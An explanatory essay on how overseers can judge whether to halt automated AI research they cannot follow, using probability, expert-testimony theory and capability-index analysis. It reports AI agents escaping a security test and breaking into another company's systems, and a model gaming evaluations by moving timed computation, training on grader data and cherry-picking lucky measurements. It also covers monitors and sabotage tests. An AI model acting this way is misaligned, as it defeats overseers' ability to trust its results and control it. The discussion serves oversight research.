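# Telling when to halt AI research that its overseers cannot follow

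## What an overseer can learn from work they cannot follow

Research programs have overseers, people or bodies with the authority to stop them, such as a chief executive, a safety committee, a funder, a university or a regulator. Overseers rarely redo the work themselves, but they have usually been able to find someone who could follow it, meaning someone who understood it well enough to judge for themselves whether its steps and conclusions were right. AI has begun to make this harder. At the largest AI companies, agents (programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks on their own, writing code and running experiments) now do much of the research, while people set the goals or approve the results. Such an automated research program produces work faster than anyone can review it, and some of the work may be beyond what reviewers can understand. Much of it goes into building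 the next generation of AI systems, so an unnoticed error or a sabotaged experiment can end up inside a system that the company then uses for further research.

The overseer of such a program still has to decide whether to continue it, using evidence other than a reading of the research.

### What halting a program means

Halting a program means stopping all or part of it until a stated condition holds. The condition distinguishes a halt from a cancellation, after which nobody expects the work to resume. An overseer who calls a halt therefore has to say at the outset exactly what stops and what would let it start again.

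In July 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's response. On July 20 it shut down the service on which it ran training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model gets a reward for successful attempts) on the latest models it meant to deploy, while other research continued. On August 7, after early evidence that its new model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined Astra to higher-security environments. Over the following week, in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers used the machines for other work, and computing power for other models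 rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

A halt that covers one model can leave the total amount of research almost unchanged. That is fine if the overseer is worried about that model, but it does not address a worry about the pace of the research or about a problem in how all of it is run.

A halt also does nothing about work that has already been let through. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that removing a flaw from a trained model means training the model again, and that the flaw may escape detection altogether. They therefore propose combining halts with rollbacks. Auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, and if those people cannot explain it, development of the research and of any release that depends on it stops until they can. After repeated failures, the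 company must roll back earlier releases.

### Too much to read, and too hard to understand

Overseers can lose track of research because there is too much of it or because it is too difficult, and the two problems call for different responses. Overseers can tell which problem they have by giving a good specialist one result, chosen at random, with no deadline. If she reaches a verdict, there are too few specialists for the volume of work. If she still cannot say whether the result is right after a year, the work is too difficult, and more specialists of the same kind will not help.

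*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) gives a rough estimate of the volume of work. It supposes 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand full-time researchers reading 250 words a minute would cover about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week, so the agents write roughly 10,000 times more than the researchers can read. The assumed output is high, because agents wait for experiments to finish and 1,000 tokens a second is very fast for a single agent. But even if the true output were a hundredth of Lermen's figure, the researchers could read only about 1% of it.

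Nobody has ever followed research by reading all of it. The director of an institute reads a summary by someone she trusts instead of the laboratory notebooks. Overseers of AI research will also depend on summaries, but the summarizer will itself be an AI system, and on Lermen's numbers it has to shrink the record about ten-thousandfold before a person sees any of it. The overseer therefore needs some reason to think that it kept the right 0.01%.

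Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand, and the testimony they collect fits this. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff have little choice but to have one copy of Astra read what another has produced, whereas people still read the code about one model generation earlier. Bodkin and colleagues also measured more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects, and the rate was by far the lowest for automated accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, the outside investigators of the Hugging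 Face attack also had to use AI to analyze the operation because it was so large.

There is less evidence about how difficult the work is to understand. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers from AI companies, government and universities. It says that researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's systems produce, and that further automation is expected to leave people with fewer outputs they can read and less time to read them. Only the trained models themselves are indisputably hard to understand, because nobody can explain in detail why a large neural network behaves as it does. For this reason, the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose do not require researchers to explain the root causes of a model's behavior.

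A halt partly helps when there is too much work to review, because reviewers can catch up or sample it while no more accumulates, but when the work is too difficult to follow, a halt helps only if somebody uses the time to find another kind of evidence. Reviewers who have too much to read can also lose the skills they need to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Those developers were learning a new tool, and senior researchers may keep their skills for longer, but a reviewer who has stopped reading code for a few years will probably struggle with some work they could once have followed.

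### How far the automation had gone by late 2026

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind the figure. The research institute Epoch AI devised the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. As Bodkin and colleagues note, a person can supervise and approve a task at AL4 without understanding it.

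OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions with less human supervision.

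The companies produced these numbers about themselves, partly by using the AI they were measuring. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, used Claude to study how staff and AI had carried them out, and used a separate Claude evaluator to assign the levels. OpenAI likewise used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded.

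METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. The staff survey behind that conclusion had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR work had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR then spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in the Indian Express, reported the main finding, which METR published on November 5, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. It also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants.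 This finding and "leads 26%" can both be true, since the index rates tasks one by one and a person can hand over a quarter of the tasks while keeping the ones that decide where the research goes.

Readers outside the company can check little of this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The public is therefore in roughly the same position with METR as a company's overseers are with its agents. It knows the conclusion and something about who reached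 it, but very little of the reasoning.

### How a novice can judge an expert

Philosophers studied this position long before AI, and some thought it nearly hopeless. John Hardwig, for example, held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001) disagrees in *Experts*. In one of his examples, someone resting in a parked car with their eyes shut hears a person nearby describing the make and color of passing cars. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold and facing away from the road. The listener then loses that reason without having learned anything about the cars.

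Goldman's main case is a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion on the subject that she trusts enough to decide between them. He compares her to a juror with two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. For experts Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use:

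1. The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'. The novice often cannot assess the premises, but she can notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. The weakness is that fluency is a skill of its own, and a language model writes equally fluently for true and for false conclusions.
2. Agreement from other supposed experts. Goldman warns that numbers alone prove little. If a guru has a thousand followers who would repeat whatever he said, their agreement adds nothing to his word. This bears directly on using several AI systems to check one another, because their independence is doubtful.
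3. Appraisals by people who can assess the experts, including formal credentials. For an AI system the nearest equivalents are benchmark scores and outside evaluators. METR itself cautions that the index it used at Anthropic measures tasks that are easy to verify, which may make the improvement look larger than it is.
4. The experts' interests and biases. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares while METR studied it, and any developer gains from appearing both fast and safe. The AI systems themselves can have something like a bias, since training can reward a system for passing a check whether or not the work is sound.
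5. The experts' track record. Goldman thought that this might be the novice's best source, since a claim can be out of her reach today and plain to her later. She cannot check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but on the day she can look at the sky.

Track records help an overseer most when research produces something that publicly works or fails. They help less with a new model, which has no record, and least with systems that perform well until the stakes are high and then fail.

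A standing objection to the whole list is that using it well takes the expertise the novice lacks. Knowing which credentials matter, or which past successes resemble the present question, already requires some knowledge of the field. The objection is strong against Goldman's aim of justifying a belief about which expert is right. An overseer deciding on a halt needs less. She usually has one program in front of her and no rival to compare it with. She needs to know whether a serious fault is likely enough to justify stopping, not which step is wrong or even what kind of fault it is, and seeing the blindfold already helps a good deal with that.

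### What a side observation is worth

Economists have studied a similar question about how much indirect evidence is worth. An employer who cannot watch an employee work sees only the result, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. In his 1979 paper *Moral Hazard and Observability*, Bengt Holmström concluded that it helps such an employer to base pay on a further observation whenever that observation carries information about the employee's hidden conduct that the result does not, however noisy it is. Economists now call this the informativeness principle.

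Write *x* for the result, *y* for the extra observation and *a* for the hidden conduct. The observation is worthless exactly when the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together factors as

f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) · h(x | a),

so that, once *x* is known, *y* no longer depends on what the employee did. In every other case some contract that uses *y* is better than any contract that ignores it.

A looser version of the result, that an observation is useful if it is correlated with hidden conduct, is a good rule of thumb, but correlation is neither sufficient nor necessary. A second report that merely copies the first is correlated with conduct and adds nothing. Rainfall is not correlated with how hard a farmhand works, yet a farmer who knows the rainfall can judge much better whether a poor harvest was the farmhand's fault. Similarly, ordinary facts about a program's circumstances, such as how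 much computing power it had or how many people were on leave, can help an overseer interpret an observation that would reveal little by itself.

Holmström's result applies only partly to oversight. His employer knows how likely each observation is under each kind of conduct, and an overseer mostly doesn't. In his model, the observation gives the employee a reason to behave, whereas an overseer wants to find out what has already happened. The model also leaves out employees who tamper with the observation. In 1991, Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for the part of a job that an employer can measure draw effort away from the parts the employer can't, and a research system trained against a monitor may similarly neglect what the monitor can't measure. Lastly, Holmström counts an observation as "useful" if it has any value at all, however small.

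### One alarm, then two

A signal is an observation that an overseer can make without following the research and that is more likely when something is wrong. Elementary probability can show how much an overseer learns from one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a research program has a hidden serious fault in 2% of weeks, and that the signal appears in 60% of weeks with a fault and 5% of weeks without one. The 2% is the base rate, the probability that something is wrong in a given week before anyone has checked for a signal.

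In 10,000 weeks there are then 200 faulty ones, and the signal fires in 120 of them. There are 9,800 sound ones, and it fires in 490. So it fires 610 times in all, and 120 of those, about 20%, are real. The same sum is quicker in odds. The signal is 60/5 = 12 times as likely in a faulty week as in a sound one, which is its likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds before the signal by that ratio:

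odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = (2/98) × 12 ≈ 0.245,

which is a probability of 19.7%.

If a second signal with the same error rates also fires, the odds grow twelvefold again, to about 2.9, and the probability of a fault is about 75%. This assumes the two signals are independent, meaning that within faulty weeks, and within sound weeks, one firing does not change the chance that the other fires. If the second signal only repeats the first, as Goldman's followers repeat their guru, then once the first has fired, the second is certain to fire whether or not there is a fault. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 20%.

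Most real pairs of signals are only partly independent. Suppose that once the first signal has fired, the second fires 80% of the time if there is a fault and 50% of the time if there isn't, because the same harmless events tend to set off both. The second signal then multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1.6, which brings the probability to about 28%. An overseer who assumed the signals were independent would put it at 75%.

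### When halting pays

Whether 20% is enough to act on depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. A false alarm leads to a needless halt, and a miss lets a fault run on. Let a needless halt cost 1 and a miss cost 20, and assume for simplicity that a halt in a faulty week averts the whole damage. If the probability of a fault is *p*, going on costs 20*p* on average and halting costs 1 − *p*. Halting is cheaper when

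p > 1 / (1 + 20) ≈ 4.8%,

or about 5%. One alarm takes the overseer to 20%, four times the threshold, so she should halt. She should do so knowing that about four alarms in five are false.

People tend to find this hard to accept, and a common instinct is to wait for confirmation. Here is what different policies cost over the 10,000 weeks, if two independent signals are available:

| Policy | Faults missed | Needless halts | Total cost |
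|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 200 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Halt every week | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Halt when the first signal fires | 80 | 490 | 2,090 |
| Halt only when both fire | 128 | 25 | 2,585 |
| Halt when either fires | 32 | 956 | 1,596 |

Halting only when both signals fire nearly eliminates needless halts, but it leads to a greater total loss than acting on one signal alone because it lets 128 faults through. The policy with the lowest total loss is to halt when either signal fires, since even when only one does, the probability of a fault is about 9%, which is above the threshold for halting.

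Such a policy is hard to keep following. With a single signal, the alarm goes off about three times a year, and a halt finds a real fault about once every nineteen months. There is about a 42% chance that the first four halts all find nothing. Lermen observes that false alarms make people complacent, and that people stop double-checking an automated process once its first few outputs have checked out. Researchers documented this pattern in other automated systems well before AI. An overseer in the example could do everything right, find no faults in the first year, and begin to ignore the signal. This is one reason to use triggers, which are conditions written down in advance that oblige the overseer to halt.

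### The numbers nobody has

Nobody knows the real values of any of these inputs for an automated research program, and the base rate is the worst of them. Here is the example again with everything else unchanged:

| Base rate | Probability after one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 42% |
| 2% | 20% | 75% |
| 5% | 39% | 88% |

At 0.2%, a single alarm is no longer enough to justify a halt. At 5%, a halt is justified even without an alarm, so the program should not be running in its present form.

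We cannot work out the base rate from published monitoring figures, because they count alarms. Anthropic says that an automatic monitor checks every action its agents take on that internal platform before they carry it out, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to people. But how often an alarm fires depends on three unknowns, which are the base rate and how often the signal fires in faulty weeks and in sound weeks. In the example, the signal fires in 6.1% of weeks. It would fire equally often in a program with no faults if its false-alarm rate were 6.1% instead of 5%. It would help to know how many of those 50 cases a week were real problems, and how many problems there were among the transcripts that no person read.

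The false-alarm rate is the easiest of the three to estimate, since most weeks are presumably sound and an overseer can count the alarms. She needs known faults to estimate how often a signal catches one. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Alan Chan and co-authors in which an organization directs an AI system to subvert the organization's research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its oversight detects this. This tests a signal only against sabotage that someone thought to plant, and the signal may do worse against faults that nobody imagined.

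How much worse a miss is than a needless halt is partly a matter of judgement. If a fault persists from week to week and its effects are reversible, a miss is little worse than a delay, since a signal that catches 60% of faults each week will catch about 94% within three weeks, provided the weekly chances are independent. Lermen considers the opposite case, a powerful misaligned system that resists correction, so that its overseers cannot revert to an earlier model, retrain or pause. A miss would then be vastly worse than 20 needless halts. Once a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a needless halt, the threshold falls below the 2% base rate and the calculation favours stopping before any signal has fired. Someone who accepts that ratio is arguing against running the program until its base rate comes down. Needless halts may also do a company less harm than they appear to. OpenAI's researchers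 put most of the computing power they lost on Astra to other uses within a week, though this also means that the halt stopped less work.

The decision is less fragile than the probabilities. Halting on one alarm pays whenever

(odds before) × (likelihood ratio) × (cost ratio) > 1,

and in the example the product is about 4.9. Any one of the three could be almost five times too high and the overseer should still halt. The base rate could be as low as 0.4%. The signal could fire only two and a half times as often in bad weeks as in good ones, or a miss could cost little more than four needless halts. If two of the three are overestimates at once, the margin can disappear: with a likelihood ratio of 4 and a cost ratio of 10, an alarm leaves the product at about 0.8, and the program should go on.

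## Unexplained jumps in capability

Test scores are among the few things an overseer can observe about an AI research program without following the research. Companies give each new model hundreds of tests, and the scores of the leading models have risen at a fairly steady pace for years. If scores suddenly rise much faster and nobody can say why, something has happened in the program that its overseers do not know about. The models may have begun to speed up their own development, or the newest one may have found a way to cheat on the tests. The cause may also be harmless, such as a bigger training run. An overseer therefore needs to know whether there was a jump and, if so, whether the explanation for it holds up.

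### How to measure a jump

A single test stops being useful once the leading models get nearly everything right, so researchers combine many tests into one index. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the new model's abilities and safety, includes an index adapted from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

The calculation uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who answered different questions. It gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* on the same scale, and it assumes that

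expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

where *k* measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *k* that best match all the scores on record. The method tolerates gaps, so a model need not have taken every test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly its own.

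The index is least certain for the newest model, because most existing tests are too easy for it, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. Near the top of a test, small differences in score reflect large differences in capability. By the formula, going from 98% to 99% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 67%, so a few lucky answers can shift the result noticeably.

To look for a change of pace, the company keeps only the models that beat all their predecessors and plots their scores against time. It then picks one of these models as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. Dividing one slope by the other gives the slope ratio:

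slope ratio = (points a year after the breakpoint) / (points a year before it).

A ratio of 1 means the pace did not change, and 2 means it doubled. Doubling matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress through automated research. The company takes this to mean roughly two years of progress in one.

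The ratio cannot at first distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single step. Suppose that an index rises by 15 points a year, that one new model arrives 6 points above the line, and that growth then continues at 15 points a year. Here is the ratio that an analyst would get by drawing a line to the new model from an earlier one that was on trend:

| Time since the earlier model | Rise in points | Points a year | Slope ratio |
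|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.5 | 51 | 3.4 |
| 4 months | 11 | 33 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 13.5 | 27 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 21 | 21 | 1.4 |

The step is the same in every row, and only the starting point differs. If the pace had doubled, the ratio would stay near 2 as new models came out, but after a single step it drifts back toward 1.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected partners for defensive work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company computed the slope ratio, which is the rate of progress after a breakpoint divided by the rate before it, with a breakpoint at each of the three preceding models, and got values from 1.86 to 4.3. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis on a forecasting blog, the lowest value compares 15.5 points a year before Claude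 Opus 4.5 with 28.8 after it, and the highest compares 15.7 before Opus 4.6 with 67.4 after it. Opus 4.6 had come out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the rate of 67.4 is based on just those two models. The analysis estimates by eye from Anthropic's chart that they are about 8 points apart, or roughly six months of progress at the old pace, whereas the ratio of 4.3 implies more than eight months. A single jump in capability would produce about the same spread of ratios.

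Anthropic also checked whether the bend came from its method. It recalculated the index after removing groups of tests and groups of models. It also refitted the index at each past release date using only the scores available then, in case every new model looks like a break in the trend when it is released. The company still reports an upward bend, but its size varied significantly with the choice of data and method, and the error bars were large.

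Anthropic then had to explain the bend. It concluded, mainly from interviews, that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. The people behind the advances it could identify confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail, but its account of the outside testing covers the model's performance on research tasks and reports no verdict from the reviewers on what caused the bend.

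Interviews are decent evidence of where an idea came from but weaker evidence of speed, since a researcher can have an idea herself and still test it in a week instead of a month because a model wrote the code. They also cover only the advances that Anthropic could identify. The company did not publish how many of the extra points those advances account for, and an overseer should worry about the rest. Everyone involved also worked for Anthropic, which would otherwise have had to declare that its own threshold had been crossed.

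Anthropic also gave three weaker reasons. It pointed out that the bend reflects any help earlier models gave in building Mythos Preview, and that nobody had yet seen what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. This matters for classifying one model, but it does not help an overseer of the whole program, who wants to know whether AI caused the bend, whichever model was responsible.

The company also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI (the geometric mean of a wide range of answers). Research also needs computing power, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if the productivity gain were about ten times larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by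 about 1.75 times. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 1.3 times on Anthropic's estimate, while a gain of less than sixfold is enough to double it on Greenblatt's. The fourfold figure is also uncertain because it comes from an informal Slack poll with 130 replies. Staff chose whether to take part and picked from fixed options after reading an example that may have influenced their answers.

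Anthropic staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions in its first weeks, but each looked smaller or different when the company followed it up. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only the positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that nobody had noticed.

### What later models showed

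Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic admitted Opus 4.7 was the weaker model. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 put it about 1 point above the old trend line and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. The line was rising by 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about five months ahead. The review *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes the difference to Mythos's larger size. Opus 4.8, released in May, was also on trend, and Anthropic (2026) judged that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

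This evidence fits a single step better than a general acceleration. It is weak evidence on whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because nine days left almost no time for any speedup to affect Opus 4.7. It does raise a question about the interviews, because if people had found an advance that improves models in general, it should have improved Opus 4.7 too, unless it came too late or works only in very large models. The results for the Opus models suggest that the cause is particular to Mythos, and its size is the obvious candidate.

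Later models reached the higher level without clearly pulling away from it. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been, and it interpreted this as growth at a constant rate. In July Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported that the model was the first in the Opus class above the line. The company saw no further change in slope but called the picture "not conclusive". By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the jump as "a one-time event" that moved the whole line up without making later progress faster.

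The scores are consistent with this but cannot establish it. On a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, the September calculation gives 159.5 for Mythos 5, 160.7 for Opus 5 and 162.0 for Mythos 5.1. The gain from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is 2.5 points in about twelve weeks, or roughly 11 points a year, a little slower than before the jump. But the 95% intervals around these scores are 9 to 11 points wide, while the old pace and twice the old pace differ by less than 4 points over three months.

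METR found that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which may still be consistent with a single step. If the underlying pace is 15 points a year, a 6-point step in the middle of a year of scores would make a line fitted to them about 1.6 times as steep, which is within METR's confidence interval. Telling the two explanations apart will require scores from more models. METR also tentatively attributed most of the present acceleration to the use of AI, while Anthropic credited people with the advances behind Mythos Preview. Both could be right, because METR's estimate covers a later period. But an overseer with only these two accounts would find it hard to tell how much of the speed-up AI had caused.

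In its June, July and September cards, Anthropic said it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling of its pace. Apart from the index, its evidence consists of internal measures that it mostly keeps private. In July it described AI's help as substantial on well-defined tasks and concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. In September it warned that some of these indicators lag, so it would have difficulty measuring a very recent acceleration.

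The wording of this test makes it slow. A company can call an acceleration sustained only after seeing it across several models, and can attribute it to AI only after an investigation. Yet in April Anthropic wrote that it intends the threshold to trigger in the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development. An overseer who waits for both conditions could wait half a year or more while the program continues at its new speed.

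Steady progress is also less reassuring than it looks, because AI could take over a large share of the research without changing the overall rate. Anthropic argues that if overall progress has not sped up, AI cannot be speeding it up, but this is true only if everything else stays the same. In September Anthropic wrote that its use of recent models had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress", which suggests that progress would otherwise have slowed. An overseer who watched only for faster progress would miss this shift.

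### Ordinary causes of a jump

The simplest explanation for a jump is that the company used more computing power to train the model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new class of models, larger than Opus. Greenblatt guessed that its training took about 10^27 arithmetic operations, roughly in line with Epoch AI's long-run trend for the industry. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether that was above the company's own trend. If extra computing power caused the jump, the pace of progress should fall back once the company's use of computing power returns to trend.

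A score can also jump without any gain in ability if the model's training data contains the test's questions or answers. Evaluators can guard against this with unpublished tests, as Anthropic did when it had Mythos Preview design RNA sequences. Training on problems that merely resemble the test is harder to guard against. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR found it markedly better than Anthropic's earlier models at a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimized the training for similar tasks, as Anthropic disclosed. The same doubt applies to the index, since most of its tests are internal ones that the company may be trying to do well on. The writer Ramez Naam rescaled the Mythos Preview result to Epoch's public scores and got a less impressive jump, but he used a Claude model to help, and at least one older score in his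 chart does not match the public figure.

A model may also cheat, and successful cheating looks like progress to anyone who sees only the score. In one test, Anthropic measured how much Mythos Preview could speed up a program that trains language models. The model found a function that ran outside the timed part and moved the computation there. In a forecasting test, it found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasts on them. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before. It excluded the affected runs, and people checked all the top scores.

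A duller form of cheating may be harder to notice. After Mythos Preview had finished speeding up another program, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. The typical running time was stable at about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. Although the difference is only 1.4%, an agent that always keeps the best of many noisy measurements can set record after record without improving anything.

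Evaluators can also change the test setup, particularly the harness (or scaffold), the software that passes tasks to the model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. In the April card, Anthropic reports a test in which models had to speed up a piece of code. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard harness and 427-fold with an experimental one, while Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold with the standard harness. On this test, the better harness therefore improved the result slightly more than a new generation of model did. Anthropic also found that a bug had limited its models to a fifth of the text that some of them could take in at once, and had to retest Opus 4.6.

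The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on it on September 3, 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, explains that the lower score came from the standard harness (the software around the model) and the higher one from a harness with OpenAI-designed features for managing what the model keeps in view. Both are real measurements, but if an overseer compared an earlier model's score on the standard harness with Astra's higher score, about 37 points of the apparent jump would come from the change of harness.

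The uncertainty can be even larger when a model becomes too capable for its test to measure reliably. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave three values for the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It did not consider these figures robust, and a month earlier it had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The lowest value would put the model slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. The highest value is more than twenty times the lowest. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, so this gap amounts to more than a year of progress. An overseer who saw only one of the three values might conclude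 that capability had jumped enormously or that it had not jumped at all, depending on the value.

### Who can say that a jump is explained

An overseer can check most of these causes without following the research, if she asks for the right evidence:

| Possible cause | What the overseer can ask for | Does checking it require someone who follows the research? |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | Records of the power used in each training run | No |
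| A changed test setup | The older model's score in the new setup | No |
| Contaminated tests | Scores on a test written after training ended | No, but somebody has to write a hard enough test |
| Cheating | A close reading of the runs with the best scores | To some extent, since a clever trick can look like good work |
| A research advance | A technical account of the advance and its effect | Yes |

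Anthropic attributed the Mythos Preview jump mainly to research advances, the only explanation here that takes an expert to check at every step. Someone must understand the advance to judge whether it could raise scores that much, and someone must know how the work was done to judge how much AI contributed. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own researchers filled both roles. An outsider can use Goldman's method and ask who is giving the explanation, what they stand to gain and whether independent experts agree. The most useful missing evidence is a published verdict from the reviewers who saw the details, which they could give without revealing the advance.

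Researchers can also easily find an explanation for a jump after it happens. A large research organization makes many changes between one model and the next, and some of them will always look like plausible causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers can convincingly explain 90% of harmless jumps and 70% of jumps that come from something wrong. A convincing explanation then multiplies the odds that something is wrong by 70/90, or about 0.8, which is little reassurance. A jump without a convincing explanation multiplies the odds by 30/10, or 3, which is modest evidence of trouble.

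A correct prediction can be strong evidence that a jump in capability is harmless. Researchers usually test an advance in small experiments before using it in a large training run, so they can often record beforehand how many points they expect it to add. Suppose they correctly predict 60% of harmless jumps but only 5% of jumps where something is wrong. A correct prediction then divides the odds that something is wrong by 12, and the lack of one multiplies them by about 2.4. An overseer can compare a dated prediction with the result even if she understands nothing about how the researchers arrived at it, much as Goldman's novice can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by looking at the sky.

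When researchers predict the effect of an advance, they can give a range so wide that nearly any result falls inside it, so the overseer should insist on a narrow one. Even a correct prediction shows only that the researchers understood the effect of their advance, and AI may still have done much of the work behind it. To check this, the overseer would need a record, made at the time, of which tasks AI carried out and which decisions people made. Interviews afterward are a poor substitute, especially once staff use AI for almost everything.

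A company that doubts the cause of a jump can train a smaller model without the supposed advance and see how much of the gain disappears. This test is more convincing than any explanation in words, though an advance that works only at large scale may not show up in a small model. Repeating the full training run without the advance would answer the question, but might cost as much as the original.

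### What a jump cannot show

The index often comes too late to prevent a jump from affecting the program. Anthropic staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the company published the bend. Training had already shown signs that the model would be very strong, and for the first time Anthropic took 24 hours to review a model's behavior before opening it to wide internal use. This was a very short halt, called because Anthropic expected a jump. The company later wrote that it had found some problems in its safety processes after using the model internally, so a day was probably not long enough.

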